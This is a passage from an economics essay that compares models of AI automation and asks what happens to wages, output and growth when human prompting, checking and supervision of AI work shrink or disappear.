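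They expect some resistance. Workers may sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them, and people may refuse to hand over private information. Some events, such as presidential elections, are also too rare to learn from. These are good reasons to expect delay, especially for unusual decisions, but not to treat judgement as permanently human. The final stage is also slow in the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, because even where the economy approaches full automation, the share of tasks done by labour eventually shrinks only as a power of time.

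Preference gives a more durable reason to keep people involved, but stating preferences can require little labour. If the patient spends £50 worth of time explaining what matters to them and machines do the rest, that time is the only human labour in the judgement. An investor who tells a fund manager to maximise returns and avoid tobacco supplies preferences for years in one sentence. But people often don't know what they want until they have thought about a particular choice, and new technology will keep producing unfamiliar choices. Growth could then depend on how fast people make up their minds. None of the three papers measures how long that takes.

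### When no task is left

Workers may gain from automation even if the tasks they keep don't especially involve judgement. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer used that seal in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad component ruins the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

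Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. Two hours on a task achieves quality 1, and all eight hours achieves quality 4. A worker who does all four tasks produces 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines do three of the tasks at quality 1, the worker spends the whole day on the fourth and output rises to 4. If the machines improve to quality 2, output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. The worker becomes more valuable each time the machines improve, as long as nobody can automate the fourth task.

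If a machine also does the fourth task, at the same quality and rent as the others, the firm can replace the worker by running several fully automated copies of the job. This requires customers to value four units of output at quality 1 as much as one unit at quality 4.

| Machine quality | Output with worker on the fourth task | Output with no worker | Copies needed to match the worker | Most the firm would pay the worker |
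|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 13 machine rents |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 5 machine rents |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 1 | 1 machine rent |

The worker's output still rises from 4 to 256, but the most the firm would pay the worker falls from the rent on 13 machines to the rent on one. If machine rents also fall, the worker's pay falls further.

Gans and Goldfarb's result that labour income can rise applies to partial automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans writes that judgement "can remain a bottleneck" in professional services, medicine and management. He adds that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

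Because automating one task changes the return to automating the next, firms may adopt tools in bundles. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find a related effect in *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (2026), where AI carries out runs of adjoining steps. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a blog essay, compares spending $10 million to automate one task when 19 others still need a person with spending it to automate the only task left. The second investment saves the whole wage, so firms will try harder to make it work. The essay raises this concern about lorry drivers, since driving is most of their job. A reader's comment beneath it warns office workers that they may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Automation of the earlier tasks could still be gradual, because under the focus mechanism each step can pay for itself while the worker stays.

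## Demirer and co-authors: a person checks the end of every chain of AI steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, workers can gain from automation as long as they keep at least one task. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can carry out every production step, but a person still has to ask for the work and check the result.

### Steps and chains

Demirer and colleagues model production as a fixed series of steps, whereas most task models ignore the order in which people do things. A firm must complete every step to make one unit of output, so the elasticity σ between steps is zero. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis pipeline, drafts a report and presents the findings.

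The firm can do each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes its output straight to another AI step, without a person checking it. The data scientist might define the question and present the findings without AI, but have AI fetch the data, build the pipeline and write the report, and then check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of AI steps a chain.

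The worker repeats the request until the AI gets the whole chain right, which gives the expected human time:

human time for a chain = time to prompt and check once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right, and the time on top is for the last step only.

Suppose a job has three steps that each take 60 minutes by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and the AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. If the worker checks every step, each takes 15/0.9 = 16.7 minutes, and the job takes 50 minutes instead of 180. If the worker checks only the final result, the AI gets all three steps right 72.9 per cent of the time, and the job takes 15/0.729, or about 21 minutes.

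A longer chain saves more checks but fails more often. With these numbers, human time per step is lowest, at 4.3 minutes, in a chain of nine or ten steps. If the AI were 99 per cent reliable, the best length would be about 100 steps.

### Why the AI gets steps that people do better

Economists usually expect a firm to give each step to whoever does it more cheaply, which they call comparative advantage. Chaining can overturn this. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, shown here in minutes:

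| Step | By hand | Prompt and check once | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step checked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three and the person checks only the last, each attempt takes 4 minutes and succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes.

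Most of the saving comes from the first step, which the AI does well but which takes 25 minutes to check, because nobody checks it when it is part of the chain. The AI does the second step only because a person doing it would break the chain and make the 25-minute check necessary again.

Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, quotes one of the co-authors, Peyman Shahidi, warning that one step that is "super hard for the AI" can undermine the entire operation. In this example, the step would have to be very hard, because the AI keeps the second step until its success rate there drops below about 12 per cent.

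The order of the work matters for the same reason. Shahidi compares teachers, who prepare lectures in advance, with tutors, who go back and forth with a student and so have fewer steps they can hand over together. The paper gives an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. If they alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the easy steps are next to each other, the AI does both, a person checks only once, and the total falls to 24.2.

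### The person at the end

Demirer and colleagues write that "a lone AI step must have its output verified", and they apply the same rule to the last step of every chain. This definition assumes human oversight. AI can work unsupervised only if a person checks a later step, so no workflow can run from start to finish without a person.

This sets a minimum for human time. In the 60-minute example, even an AI that never fails leaves 15 minutes of work, so output per hour of labour can rise at most twelvefold. A two-step example in the paper also has a minimum. The work takes 14 units of time by hand. As AI improves, the time falls slowly to 10.3 units, then quickly to 4 once the AI is reliable enough to chain both steps. The remaining 4 units are the time to prompt and check the second step.

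The size of the floor depends on how checking time grows with the length of the chain. Demirer and colleagues assume that it doesn't grow, so reading the data scientist's report takes the same effort whether or not AI also did the analysis. This seems optimistic. A data scientist who didn't build the pipeline has less sense of what the numbers should look like, and may have to inspect it to find out why sales doubled in March. In a footnote, they allow that checking could take longer for longer chains, and argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra time is less than the added step would take on its own. In the 60-minute example, one check at the end beats three separate checks as long as each hidden step adds less than about 11 minutes to it.

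The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so an AI that fails on today's report may well get it right on the next try. Suppose instead that it fails on the same cases every time, and the worker has to do those by hand. With three separate checks, the job takes 63 minutes on average. With one check at the end, it takes 64 minutes if the worker has to redo everything after a failure, and 33 if the worker can find the faulty step and redo only that. So the gain from chaining depends partly on how easily a person can find an error in steps that nobody checked along the way.

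### Setting human checking time to zero

The 15 minutes cover prompting, which is a small form of direction, and checking. If machines take over both, a step done by AI takes no human time, however often the AI fails. The firm therefore gives AI the whole workflow, and human time falls from 21 minutes to zero. The order of the steps also stops mattering, because reordering them can no longer save any human checks.

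If machines take over only the checking, the worker still has to write the prompt. If that takes 5 of the 15 minutes and software reruns the failures, the worker spends 5 minutes per job, and output per hour can rise at most 36-fold instead of twelvefold.

If checking costs nothing, the model can't determine chain length, because every way of dividing the work between chains costs the same. To determine it, we have to include the cost of running the AI, which Demirer and colleagues set to zero on the grounds that firms pay for a subscription. Suppose each attempt at a step costs £1, the AI is 90 per cent reliable, and a failed check means rerunning the chain. A 15-minute human check costs £10 at the clerk's wage of £40 an hour.

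| Cost of one check | Best number of steps between checks | Cost per completed step |
|---|---|---|
| £10 (a person) | 6 | £5.02 |
| £1 (software) | 3 | £1.83 |
| £0.10 (software) | 1 | £1.22 |

If a chain means the stretch between two checks, cheap automatic checks make chains shorter, because checking every step catches mistakes before the AI wastes more runs on them. But the stretch without a person grows to cover the whole workflow.

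Over the long run, firms in the model also change how they group tasks into jobs. A job's wage equals the total skill that its tasks require, and passing work from one person to another takes time. While people still check AI's work, AI could make jobs broader or narrower. It reduces the skill that the remaining tasks require, which makes it cheaper to combine them in one job, but it also makes each hand-off cheaper. If people no longer prompt and check the AI, the job and its hand-offs disappear. If customers insist that a person present the findings, the data scientist's job shrinks to the presentation.

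An earlier draft of the paper shows how checking can change a job before that point. A step takes a worker with 5 units of skill 5 units of time, which costs 25. With AI, a worker with 1 unit of skill can do the checking in eight rounds of 1 unit of time each, which costs 8. The firm chooses the AI even though the work takes longer. This assumes that the cheaper worker recognises a correct answer as reliably as the expert would.

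### The three-input production function

Demirer and colleagues also add up many firms into a production function for the whole economy:

Y = [θ_A A^ρ + θ_M M^ρ + (1 − θ_A − θ_M) K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is the labour that manages AI by prompting and checking it, M is manual labour and K is capital. The θs are weights, and ρ is negative, so σ is below 1 and each input is essential. Better AI reduces the managing labour needed for the same output, and AI itself isn't a separate input.

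Lowering A alone is the wrong way to represent automated oversight in this equation. With σ = 0.5, equal weights and all inputs equal to 1, output is 1. If software halves the need for checkers and we set A to 0.5, output falls to 0.75. If we set A to zero, output falls to zero. Output falls because a lower A represents a shortage of checkers, but the firms no longer need the missing checkers.

The weights would also have to change, because the paper derives a condition that ties them to the time each kind of work takes. That condition fails when checking takes no time, so we have to go back to the single firm. Its output is the smaller of the amounts its AI managers and its manual workers can support. Automatic prompting and checking remove the first limit, and they also remove the second because the firm then gives AI the manual steps too. That leaves only capital, which the paper holds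 fixed, so we can't use the model to work out how far output would rise.

Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that the function holds only along one path of input combinations, because all firms in this part of the model organise work identically and differ only in how well AI performs for them. Manual labour is always the same share of output on that path, and an economy without human checkers is far from it.

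### A checker that misses errors

The model implicitly assumes that human checks are perfect. The worker repeats the chain "until it succeeds", which requires spotting every failure and never rejecting good work. Because no bad output leaves the firm, there is nothing to answer for, and accountability costs nothing in the model.

We can drop this assumption for people and software alike. Let p be the chance that the AI gets the whole chain right, and m the share of bad outputs that the checker misses. If the checker accepts all good work, then

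share of accepted output that is bad = (1 − p)m ÷ [p + (1 − p)m]

| Work checked | Chance AI gets it right | Bad output if checker misses 5% | Misses 10% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 90% | 90% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Three-step chain at 90% | 73% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Nine-step chain at 90% | 39% | 7.3% | 14% | 24% |
| The paper's chain with a hard step | 26% | 13% | 22% | 37% |

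In the three-step chain, a checker that misses a tenth of the errors cuts the share of bad output from 27 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Checking each step separately with the same software would only lower that to 3.3 per cent. The chain in which AI takes over steps that people do better fails three times out of four, so the checker lets more errors through, and more than a fifth of the output it accepts is bad. The case for overturning comparative advantage is therefore weakest where the checker, human or machine, is unreliable.

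Whether the firm should accept such a checker depends on what a mistake costs. In the three-step chain, human prompting and checking costs £13.70 per job on average. Ignoring the price of the software, software that does both and misses 10 per cent of errors is cheaper than a person who misses none if a bad output costs the firm less than about £380. If the person misses 5 per cent of errors, that threshold rises to about £765. The firm would probably take the software for a routine sales report but might not for a court filing.

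A second automatic check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If each check missed a tenth of the errors, the two together would miss one error in a hundred, and bad output would fall to about 0.4 per cent. The second check would add nothing if it missed the same errors as the first.

### Three tests of the model

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions about where AI steps occur. Their main dataset covers 17,925 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, the American occupational database that Eloundou and colleagues also used. They count a task as done by AI if it appears in data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which gives 2,347 tasks, or 13 per cent. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini put them in sequence. Their second source is 525 groups of business processes, containing 13,482 steps that practitioners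 had already listed in order.

Both datasets support the first prediction, that AI steps come in runs. The average run in O\*NET is 1.45 tasks long, which is longer than random reshuffling produces. In the business processes it is 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance. But most runs contain a single step, so long chains were still rare in these data.

The second is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. In a sample of 10,708 O\*NET tasks, AI is about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also does the one just before or just after. The difference drops to between 4 and 6 points when tasks are compared within similar occupations or similar kinds of task. The business processes had too few matching steps for this test.

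The third is that scattered AI-friendly steps lead to less use of AI. The O\*NET data show no clear effect. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scattering goes with a share of AI steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the business-process data recording the order of work better. That is plausible, but these data have their own weakness, because only 15 per cent of the steps matched an O\*NET task closely enough to be given its AI labels, and the researchers counted all the others as manual. When they varied the cut-off for a match, the estimate stayed negative but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

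None of the three tests provides direct evidence about the human check. We would expect clustering if firms were trying to reduce the number of checks, but also if neighbouring tasks were alike or if moving material in and out of a chat window were a nuisance. The Claude data classify conversations as augmenting or automating according to how people used Claude, but the classification doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the final output. It also ignores where a task falls in the workflow, so some tasks labelled automated come just before a manual one, which the economic model's definition rules out. Demirer and colleagues therefore merge the two labels in their main tests. When they looked at automated tasks alone, the effects of neighbouring steps were smaller and often statistically insignificant. To test the assumption, researchers would need records of who checked the last step, how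 long the check took, and what happened when nobody checked.

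## Ide and Talamàs: people who know more than the AI handle its exceptions

In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person checks the end of every chain of AI steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) let AI finish a job without any check, and people step in only when it gets stuck. They assume that the AI always knows less than the most knowledgeable people, so somebody can always solve problems that it can't.

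### The knowledge hierarchy

The model builds on a theory the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. Experts have limited time, and much of what they know is hard to write down. A firm therefore gives routine work to less knowledgeable people, who send the experts only the problems they can't solve. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

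Each job in the model takes a worker one unit of time and comes with a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge z solves every problem up to difficulty z, so someone with knowledge 0.75 solves three-quarters of them. A job produces one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise. A worker who is stuck can ask a "solver", who spends h units of time on the question whether or not she knows the answer.

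A team of n workers sends its solver n(1 − z) questions on average. The firm hires just enough workers to fill her time, which gives her span of control:

n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z))

If h is 1/2 and the workers have knowledge 0.75, she can support eight of them. The team solves every problem she can solve, so its output is n(z) times her knowledge.

In the numerical examples below, h is 1/2 and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without AI, people with knowledge above about 0.76 become solvers, and the most knowledgeable person earns 1.58, compared with the 1 she could produce alone.

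### AI that works and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. One unit of compute runs one agent, which can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. There is so much compute that people can't supervise or consult all the agents, so some agents have to work alone. The rent for an agent is therefore what it produces alone, which equals its knowledge, z_AI.

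An autonomous AI can do jobs and also answer workers' questions. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Klarna, a payments company that automated more than 700 customer-service roles with OpenAI's models. A non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, so a person has to take on every job. Their example is the customer-service tool that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, which only suggested replies.

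The two kinds benefit different people. Solving the model for an AI with knowledge 0.85 gives these earnings:

| Person | No AI | AI only advises | AI works and advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable (0) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable (1) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

If the AI can only advise, much of the compute stands idle and its rent falls to zero. A person who knows nothing can then take on jobs, ask the AI for free and earn 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, its advice costs as much as it would have produced by working, and the same person earns 0.43. The most knowledgeable person is better off with an AI that can also work alone, because it gives her cheap workers to supervise, whereas an AI that only advises competes with her as a solver.

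Autonomy raises output because agents with nobody to advise can still produce something. Such an agent with knowledge 0.85 completes 85 per cent of its jobs if it is autonomous and none if it isn't. A law that required a person to take on every job would therefore lower output, but it would also raise the pay of the least knowledgeable people. Ide and Talamàs point out this trade-off for governments considering restrictions on autonomy.

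Autonomous AI also leaves some people worse off. When the AI's knowledge level is 0.425, only people with knowledge above about 0.61 earn more than they would without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), reports that at an AI knowledge level of 0.85, people below 0.63 and above 0.95 gain and everyone in between loses.

Ide and Talamàs think autonomy may explain why the evidence on who benefits from AI is mixed. In most experiments with AI assistants, the weakest performers gained most. But Berger and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that after ChatGPT's release firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as we would expect if AI was doing routine work itself. The explanation is reasonable, although job advertisements change for many reasons. It is also hard to sort the experiments by whether the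 AI worked autonomously or as an assistant. Ide and Talamàs count Noy and Zhang's writing experiment as a study of AI assistance, yet many participants who had ChatGPT submitted its first output unedited.

### Pay just below full knowledge

The model assumes human oversight by letting people's knowledge go up to 1 while keeping the AI's below 1. In their first draft, Ide and Talamàs (2023) explained that they wanted to study the labour market and left "artificial superintelligence" for future research. The later text gives a technical reason for the restriction, that the equilibrium jumps when the AI's knowledge is exactly 1. Their slides from the Bank of Spain in November 2025 still include the restriction.

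The wage formula shows how large the jump is. A solver who supervises AI workers keeps what the team produces after paying rent for the agents:

w(z) = n(z_AI)(z − z_AI) = (z − z_AI)/(h(1 − z_AI))

For the most knowledgeable person, z is 1, so the two brackets cancel and her pay is 1/h, or 2, however good the AI is. A different formula applies when the AI has full knowledge, and its derivation comes after the table.

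| AI's knowledge | AI agents per supervisor | Share of people who supervise AI | Pay of a person with knowledge 0.9 | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| 0.425 | 3.5 | 30% | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 4.8% | 1.03 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.94 | 2 |
| 1 | no supervisor needed | 0% | 0.95 | 1 |

The supervisor's pay stays the same as the AI improves. A better AI asks for help less often, but she supervises more agents, so she still gets two questions, whether from 3.5 agents or from 200. She has time for both and can always answer them. The value of what the agents solve without her just covers their rent, so her pay comes from the two answers.

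An AI with knowledge 1 never asks for help. It produces 1 when it works alone, so its rent is 1. A person with knowledge z can still work with an AI solver, and since firms make no profit in this model, n(z)(1 − w) must equal the solver's rent of 1. This gives

w(z) = 1 − h(1 − z)

The most knowledgeable person now earns 1, half of what she earned when the AI was at 0.99. Supervising people would also pay her exactly 1. This agrees with the online appendix, where Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people lose when such an AI is introduced. In this example, they earn 1 instead of the 1.58 they would earn without AI.

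So high pay for people who supervise AI doesn't show that their role is secure. At 0.99, the top supervisor looks more important than ever, with 200 agents and twice the pay she could earn alone, but all of that depends on the one problem in a hundred that an agent can't solve. Her wage gives no warning of this, unlike in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring example, where there is some warning because the most a firm would pay the last worker falls as the machines improve.

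The number of supervisors is more informative, but it can also mislead because it rises before it falls. Without AI, 24 per cent of people supervise somebody. An AI at 0.425 takes over routine work and raises that share to 47 per cent, which would look like evidence that AI creates oversight jobs. The share then falls to 15 per cent at 0.85 and 1 per cent at 0.99. Between 0.425 and 0.99, the combined pay of the people who supervise AI falls by about 98 per cent, although the best-paid of them still earns the same amount.

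Output changes very little when the last supervisor goes. When agents can solve a share 0.99 of problems, a team of 200 would complete 198 jobs alone, and the supervisor adds two. At 1, they complete all 200. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, a fixed amount of oversight stopped output from ever doubling. Oversight doesn't limit output that way here, because the firm loses only one job for each unsolved problem and can run agents without a supervisor. In this model, the assumption about human oversight therefore has a large effect on wages but almost none on growth.

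The 2024 version also considers an economy with more compute than jobs to use it on. Compute is then free, and everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed. An AI at 0.99 would leave 99 people in 100 unemployed, yet the most knowledgeable person would still earn 2. If the AI reached 1 in this economy, her pay would drop to zero, because AI agents could do every job as well as she could, for free. All the income would go to whoever owned the opportunities to produce.

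### Why AI never supervises AI

In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms never use AI both as workers and as the solver above them. An AI solver has the same knowledge as an AI worker, so it can't solve any problem that the worker can't. If that knowledge is 0.85, a team of 13.3 agents produces 11.3 units with or without an AI solver, so a firm that added one would waste the 0.85 it paid in rent.

This result comes from having only one AI in the economy. Ide and Talamàs defend that choice by pointing out that firms can rent compute to run any model, so they will run the best one. Their online appendix shows that a weaker AI disappears if it needs about as much compute as the best AI, but may survive if it needs much less.

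Two AIs that differ enough can form a hierarchy without people. Suppose a strong AI has knowledge 0.99, and a weak one has 0.85 but needs only 60 per cent as much compute. A unit of compute produces 0.99 running the strong AI alone and 1.42 running the weak one alone. It produces 1.47 in teams where one strong agent answers questions from 13.3 weak ones, so firms would put AI in both layers. If teams have only two layers, competition from the strong AI also lowers the most knowledgeable person's pay from 2 to 1.6, because it raises the rent of the weak agents she would supervise.

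AI could supervise AI of equal ability if the two failed on different problems. The model excludes this because it gives knowledge only one dimension, so any two agents at 0.85 fail on the same 15 per cent of problems. If a second AI's failures were unrelated to the first's, it would solve 85 per cent of the questions it received. The team would then produce 13.0 units for a rent of 12.2, which is profitable. It is uncertain whether real AI systems differ that much, and Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that they tend to share blind spots.

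### Reviewing work that nobody asked about

In all these examples, an agent knows when it is stuck. It never submits a wrong answer believing it is right, so the solver only handles exceptions, and nobody needs to check the rest of the work. She also has no harm to take responsibility for, because a failed job simply produces nothing. Real language models make confident mistakes, which is a large part of why firms want people to oversee them.

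Suppose the solver also has to spend 5 per cent of her time reviewing each agent, whether or not it asks for help. Her span becomes 1/(0.05 + h(1 − z_AI)). She can supervise 3 agents when z_AI is 0.425, 8 when it is 0.85 and 18 when it is 0.99, but never more than 20.

If a law required this review even for an AI that never fails, one person could review 20 agents and the rest of the compute would stand idle. Idle compute earns no rent, so the reviewer would keep all 20 units of output, ten times what the top supervisor earned before. Repealing the law would cut the reviewer's earnings to at most 1 unit. So oversight can be very highly paid even when it adds nothing to production.

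Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, builds a model around this kind of review time. Each subordinate takes up some of a manager's time, and AI reduces the routine part of it. A fixed part, f, remains for what Farach calls fork decisions, where work could go in different directions and nobody can easily try each one first. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write the short everyday items, but an editor has to decide whether to publish a disputed story.

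However good the AI gets, the span can't exceed 1/f. A manager who spends 20 per cent of her time on each subordinate, including 2 points on fork decisions (f = 0.02), can manage five people. If AI cuts the routine part to a hundredth, she can manage about 46, and the limit is 50. If all 20 points were routine, the same improvement would let her manage 500, and further improvements could raise that number without limit.

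The span is limited only because each subordinate requires a fixed amount of time. Farach shows that a fixed amount of time per project can't limit the span by itself. An editor's policy on anonymous sources covers any number of reporters, but the more reporters there are, the longer the editor spends deciding on their contested stories.

Farach acknowledges that f is assumed rather than measured. It may represent judgement, uncertainty that nobody could resolve, or accountability, and the model doesn't separate them. The difference matters for automation because a better AI could take over judgement but couldn't by itself change who is legally responsible. Farach also notes that computation can replace a judgement when trials are easy to run in parallel. A programmer who can't choose between three designs can have AI build and test all three. An editor can't test versions of a story this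 way, because publishing any of them could lead to a lawsuit.

If AI also made the fork decisions, f would be zero and the span unlimited, but every team would still have a human manager because the production function includes exactly one per team. She receives a fixed share of the team's output under a rule that Farach calls a convention, so we can't infer from her pay whether the firm still needs her.

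Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, by contrast, assume that a person or an AI can fill any post in a firm's hierarchy, including the managerial ones. The firm chooses whichever costs less after allowing for risk. The risks with people include mistakes, absence and resignation, while those with AI are unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm spreads the cost of developing the AI over all the posts the AI fills.

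Suppose a human team leader costs £80,000 a year plus £5,000 for risk. An AI costs £10,000 to run and £45,000 for risk, plus its share of a £2 million development cost. If the firm uses it in 50 posts, that share is £40,000, the total is £95,000, and the person keeps the job. If the firm uses it in 200 posts, the total falls to £65,000 and the firm gives the whole post to the AI. Costs add up in this model, so the firm has no reason to divide a task between a person and an AI unless they cost the same or a rule sets a minimum human share. If a rule reserved a fifth of this post for a person, the post would cost £69,000 a year, £4,000 more than with the AI alone.

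Accountability can keep a person in the post here, but it enters the model only as a cost. At 200 posts, the AI's risk would have to cost £65,000 instead of £45,000 before the firm went back to a human team leader. Banerjee and colleagues take such figures as given, and say their model doesn't fully describe how difficult problems move up the hierarchy or how firms divide formal responsibility between people and AI. The model can therefore show when an AI manager would be cheaper, but not whether it could handle the exceptions. Finding that out would require testing AI agents as managers.

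In Ide and Talamàs's model, the AI's knowledge determines both how many agents a person can supervise (the span) and whether anyone needs that person. The other two models separate these questions. In Farach's model, the span can grow a great deal, but the human manager is assumed to stay. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the firm can replace the manager as soon as the AI's cost, adjusted for risk, falls below hers, even if the span hasn't changed.

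## Jones and Tonetti: growth limited by the tasks people still do

Removing the last human supervisor hardly changes output in Ide and Talamàs's model, because an unsolved problem spoils only one job. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, every task is essential to everything the economy produces. If people permanently keep even 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

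### Machines improve and people hardly do

Jones and Tonetti start from the task model, with σ set to 0.3, and ask how fast machines and people have improved at the tasks they do. They had ChatGPT list the tasks that American industries have needed since 1950 and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

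When machines take over a task, people have more time for the others. At σ = 0.3, this effect alone should raise productivity per worker by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 per cent a year. Productivity per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, actually grew by 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at any given task. Jones and Tonetti find this believable. They doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950 was. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

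Most growth therefore came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had stopped doing this in 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, the American private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its later TFP growth.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

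To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. A 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4.1 per cent more productive but people only 0.5 per cent more productive. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Because research uses the same output as everything else, automating the production of goods also automates the production of ideas. More output then funds more research, which leads to better machines and further automation.

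### The value of unlimited machines

How much would output rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks? In the task model, output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ is a sum with one term for each task. Under competition, a task's share of that sum equals its share of total costs. When σ is below 1 the power is negative, so the term for an unlimited task shrinks to zero. If tasks making up a share s of costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and therefore

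new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. At σ = 0.3, unlimited software would raise GDP by 0.9 per cent. Jones and Tonetti count cognitive work as half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. The formula gives a GDP gain of 19 per cent from unlimited cognitive work (they report 18).

The same formula applies to oversight. Suppose oversight accounts for 5 per cent of costs, people keep supplying the same amount of it, and everything else becomes unlimited.

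| What becomes unlimited | Share of costs | Output at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | × 1.005 | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.05 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | × 1.11 | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 2.6 |
| Everything except oversight | 95% | × 2.1 | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 1,090 |

At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6 times, less than the American economy grows in 70 years at its ordinary rate of 2 per cent a year. At σ = 0.5, it rises 20 times. Automating part of the oversight helps less than one might expect. At σ = 0.3, output rises 4.9 times if machines take over half of the oversight, and 7.2 times if they take over four-fifths.

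After this one-off gain, output per person grows only as fast as people improve. Jones and Tonetti put that at 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection" to fit the low historical estimates. At that rate, income takes about 140 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. With the published parameters, growth eventually slows to about 0.2 per cent, because people improve through new ideas and new ideas become harder to find.

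The figure of 3.6 is too low in one respect, because it keeps the number of overseers fixed even though machines have taken nearly everyone else's job. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, so if oversight is 5 per cent of costs and all of it is labour, overseers earn about 7.5 per cent of all wages. If the rest of the workforce moved into oversight and did it equally well, there would be about 13 times as much oversight, and output would rise by a factor of 48 instead of 3.6. Many of them would make poor overseers, but with everything else unlimited, even doubling effective oversight would double output. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let people move to the remaining tasks. This doesn't change the final growth rate, because people can only move once.

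### The share of tasks that machines never do

In the simulations, whether people will always be needed depends on one parameter. Jones and Tonetti rank the tasks from most to least suited to machines. A machine's advantage over a person at each task is the general level of technology multiplied by a number specific to that task. If that number is zero, the advantage stays at zero however much technology improves.

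Jones and Tonetti try three values for the share of tasks that machines can never do: 3 per cent, zero and −3 per cent. A negative share means that machines have some ability even at the task that suits them least, so they take over every task once wages are high enough. In the baseline case, where the share is zero, people always have something to do, but their share of tasks shrinks towards nothing. All three values fit the record since 1950, so we can't tell from the historical data which one is right.

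If machines take over everything, output depends only on capital and how productive it is. The economy in the model invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital a year to wear. At first a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, so capital would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If better technology doubled capital's productivity, capital would grow by 11 per cent a year, and if productivity doubled again, by 27 per cent. As research keeps raising productivity, growth has no upper limit, and income in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date. In reality something else would run short first. The Conversable Economist blog points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

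Jones and Tonetti run the simulations with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow version, machines improve at the rate they have in American private business since 1950. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Jones presented somewhat faster paths in slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026. The table gives income per person in the baseline case, as a multiple of what it would be if growth stayed constant.

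| Year | Slow version, March draft | Slow version, May slides | Fast version, March draft | Fast version, May slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
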